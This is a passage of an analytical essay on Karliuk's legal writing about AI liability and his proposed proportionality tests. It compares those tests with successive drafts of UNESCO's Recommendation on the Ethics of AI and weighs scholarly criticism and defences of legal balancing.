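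Much of the article is about who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm. Karliuk considered several existing legal models and found a difficulty with each. Owners are liable for their animals, which also act on their own, but these rules are mostly meant for pets, which are normally harmless. Stricter rules, like those for wild animals, might discourage inventors. Courts can hold a company liable without supposing that it has free will, so they could treat a robot the same way. But a company's actions can always be traced to people, which may not be true of an AI system's actions. Russian law also has a stricter standard for dangerous activities such as driving, though someone would have to decide which AI systems were dangerous enough to fall under it.

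Some scholars argue that nothing in principle prevents the law from holding AI systems themselves liable. The council's website displays that claim as a highlighted quotation, which makes it look like Karliuk's own view. In the article he only reported it, and left open whether such liability was necessary or desirable, "at least at the present stage". He thought holding programmers or users liable might be more effective but could slow innovation. UNESCO's member states later took a firmer position. UNESCO's rapporteur reported a strong consensus in the 2021 talks for keeping a provision against giving AI systems legal personality.

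To show how flexible legal personality can be, Karliuk cited a 2017 New Zealand law that made the Whanganui River a legal entity. UNESCO's staff cited the same law in their April 2020 background paper as evidence that some societies do not see people as separate from the environment. Lawyers often use the river as an example, so the overlap proves little, but it adds slightly to the other similarities between that paper and Karliuk's writing.

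He ended the article by asking what goals people are pursuing in developing AI and how effective it will be. The Russian version has another question, missing from the English one, about whose interests should prevail.

There is much less evidence of what Karliuk has said publicly about the Recommendation's aims. In the notice for his Brussels talk on "AI for the Common Good", Thai described the main purpose as human-centred AI that serves people's interests, "and not the other way around". Thai wrote this before the talk, so it is not a record of Karliuk's views.

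### From conflicting principles to three tests

Karliuk made his case for proportionality in the 2023 commentary *Proportionality principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*. He begins the abstract by pointing out that lists of principles conflict and give no order of priority, a problem UNESCO's staff had also raised in 2020. In an example from the staff paper, a developer may need a larger dataset to make a system less biased, but collecting more data can reduce people's privacy. The developer can't work out what to do from a guideline that only lists fairness and privacy.

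Second, he argues that today's dominant AI methods have externalities, which are harms to people other than those who choose the method. He is particularly concerned about the environment. A company can build a fair and transparent system and still use a great deal of energy to train it.

Karliuk proposes that an AI method be used only if it passes tests of necessity, desirability and suitability. Two of these are familiar from European law, where a measure is suitable if it can achieve its aim, and necessary if no less harmful measure would achieve it equally well. Courts then usually ask whether the benefit is worth the harm, a step known as balancing. Karliuk cites a well-known case from 1970, in which a German company lost a deposit for not using all of its export licence and challenged the loss. The European Court of Justice upheld the deposit scheme, finding that it was necessary and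 that the burden on traders was not excessive.

Desirability is not one of the usual legal tests, and the abstract does not define it. It seems to replace balancing, and it could be broader, since it allows a critic to ask whether anyone should pursue the aim at all.

Finally, Karliuk suggests applying the tests to the decision to use AI at all, not only to the choice of AI method. This may be the most valuable part of his argument, because someone who has to justify only the method can assume that some kind of AI should be used.

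Karliuk also argues that in at least some situations the conflict between principles is a false dichotomy. He may have had more efficient training methods in mind. His reference list includes research on the energy used to train language models, along with papers on learning from very few examples and on training with less precise arithmetic, which needs less computing power. If a developer can get the same result with less data and less power, there is no need to sacrifice privacy or the environment for accuracy.

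This is a good reason to look for a better method before accepting a trade-off, but a better method will not remove every conflict. For example, an auditor checking whether a system treats disabled people fairly needs to know who is disabled. Some people will not want to reveal this, and a more efficient algorithm does not resolve that conflict.

### How UNESCO's clause changed

The Recommendation has its own principle of proportionality, but Karliuk said in a note that he was not interpreting it. He also left out "do no harm", which the Recommendation pairs with proportionality, because he considered it related but distinct. He accepted that it could guide the balancing of other principles.

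The clause first appeared in UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020). The expert group revised it for the draft UNESCO sent to governments that September, and it reached its final form in UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021). The wording UNESCO published after the vote is almost identical to the June 2021 text.

| | May 2020 | September 2020 | June 2021 |
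|---|---|---|---|
| Choice that needs justifying | Which AI method to use | Which AI method to use | Whether to use AI, and which method |
| Relation to the aim | "Desirable and proportional" to a given aim | "Desirable and proportional" to a legitimate aim | "Appropriate and proportional" to a legitimate aim |
| Effect on UNESCO's values | No "excessive" infringement | No infringement | No infringement, and no violation or abuse of human rights |
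| Scientific basis | Not mentioned | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Final decision by a human | Not mentioned | In matters of life and death | Also where effects are irreversible or hard to reverse |
| Uses ruled out | None | None | Social scoring and mass surveillance |

Karliuk's tests are closer to the 2020 drafts than to the text that states adopted. Both drafts included the word "desirable", which was gone by June 2021. Both also covered only the choice of method, and Karliuk starts there before extending his argument to AI as a whole. The May version is closest, because the experts did not add "do no harm" until September. Karliuk probably knew the early drafts well and may have worked out his argument while they were current. The similarity doesn't show that he wrote the clause, since UNESCO put the May version out for public consultation and anyone could have built on it.

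Removing "excessive" was a more important change than it looks. The May wording allowed a method to infringe UNESCO's values as long as the infringement was proportionate, which is how balancing normally works. Read literally, the later versions allow no infringement at all. That would rule out many systems, since most use some personal data and all use energy. Yet the adopted text also allows proportionate limits on human rights. The easiest way to reconcile the two passages is to say that a justified limit is not an infringement, but officials would then again have to decide which limits are justified.

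The general paragraph on conflicts between principles also changed. In September 2020 the experts described trade-offs as "inevitable". The adopted text says only that there "may be tensions", which is closer to Karliuk's view that some conflicts are not real.

The rule against social scoring and mass surveillance was added late in the drafting. GPD was still quoting the older wording of the clause at the end of April 2021, and in August it welcomed the language on scoring and surveillance as an addition. Delegates most likely added the rule during the informal talks in June, which began with the paragraph containing this clause. UNESCO's rapporteur did not record who proposed it. In April, the European Commission had proposed banning social scoring by public authorities, and GPD noted that the new language was in line with the EU's efforts. Delegates may have borrowed the idea from the Commission,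 but there is no record that they did.

Digital Watch's *UNESCO adopts recommendation on ethics of AI* overstates the rule on social scoring and mass surveillance by calling it an explicit ban. The wording is only that AI systems "should not be used" for these purposes, and the Recommendation is not binding. The clause also leaves both terms undefined, so a government could say that its camera network was for ordinary policing.

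Even so, for the worst uses, a flat rule is safer than Karliuk's tests alone, which a determined official might find a way to pass. A government that wanted cars to sacrifice low-rated citizens might argue that its scheme served a legitimate aim, such as encouraging people to obey the law, and that nothing milder would work as well. The dispute would then be about whether the scheme was desirable. The adopted text makes that argument unnecessary because it rules out social scoring whatever its aim.

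### Predicting how a child's life will turn out

Karliuk cites a 2020 *MIT Technology Review* article by Karen Hao about AI's failure to predict children's futures. In the study it covered, researchers tried to predict outcomes such as school grades from detailed records of children and their families. The complex machine-learning models did barely better than simple statistical ones, and neither kind was very accurate.

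Suppose that in 2020 a city had wanted to use one of the complex models to decide which families a social worker should visit. The model would have had trouble with the suitability test, since a model that predicts badly will send social workers to the wrong homes. It would also have failed the necessity test, because a simple model worked almost as well, needed much less information about each family, and was easier to explain to a parent who objected. This is a convincing example of a false dichotomy between accuracy and privacy, since the extra data would have added very little accuracy.

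The example also supports the requirement for rigorous scientific foundations, which the experts added to UNESCO's clause in September 2020. A city that had to show evidence before buying the software would have found the problem early.

But the finding is from 2020, and AI has improved a lot since then. Children's lives may be hard to predict with any method, because so much depends on chance and on events that nobody records. But if a newer model were much more accurate, it could pass the tests of suitability and necessity. The city would still have to ask whether it wanted officials to label a child as a likely failure, and whether the label might affect how teachers treated that child. These are questions of desirability, the least clearly defined of Karliuk's tests. As AI gets better, the two more precise tests will rule out fewer systems, so more decisions will depend on desirability.

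### Weighing things that have no common measure

Critics of proportionality object that balancing requires an impossible comparison, because no unit can measure both a family's privacy and the time a social worker saves. The American judge Antonin Scalia said in 1988 that this kind of balancing was like judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy".

Czarnocki (2024), writing about the EU's digital laws, lists related criticisms of proportionality. Critics say it is utilitarian, because it seems to treat rights as quantities to add up, and relativist about rights, because a strong enough opposing interest might override any right. They also say it lets judges make policy while appearing to apply the law.

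Karliuk's references include two of the main defenders of balancing. One of them, the German legal theorist Robert Alexy, argues that a court asks how seriously a measure interferes with one principle, such as privacy, and how important it is to satisfy another, such as efficiency, rather than comparing the two directly. The court can grade each as light, moderate or serious. If a city published families' medical records to save its staff an hour a week, the interference would be serious and the benefit light, so the measure would fail even without a common unit for measuring privacy and efficiency.

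Alexy's method is persuasive when the two grades are far apart. When both grades are serious, it produces a tie, which he would generally leave to the legislature. A company deciding whether to release a product has much less claim to settle such a question than an elected parliament does.

Kai Möller, another theorist on Karliuk's list, defends balancing as a form of moral reasoning. On this view, the judge explains why one interest should take priority in the case, without measuring anything. This answers the objection about units, since people give reasons for difficult choices all the time. But it weakens the claim that proportionality resolves conflicts between principles, because it is the reasons that resolve them, and careful people may disagree about those reasons.

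Czarnocki replies that balancing is inevitable in EU digital law because proportionality is part of its structure. He recommends virtue ethics, which focuses on the decision-maker's character and judgement, as a guide to balancing well. Balancing is also inevitable under UNESCO's text, since states are supposed to take proportionality into account whenever principles conflict. This inevitability is a good answer to anyone who wants to abolish balancing, but it does not show that the results will be reliable.

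A more practical difficulty is that a company or ministry may be the first to judge whether its own AI system is proportionate, and it has an obvious interest in finding the harm small and the benefit large. ForHumanity (2025), a non-profit that develops audit criteria for AI, describes proportionality in law as a safeguard against excessive use of government power. In that setting, the government normally has to defend its measure before an independent court. Czarnocki notes that private parties already do some of the balancing themselves when they assess risks under EU law.

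Karliuk's tests would still be useful if the organisation applied them itself, because it would have to state its aim and explain why a simpler method would not do. Outsiders could check both answers against evidence. A claim that the system was desirable would be much harder to check, especially if the people it might harm had no part in the decision.
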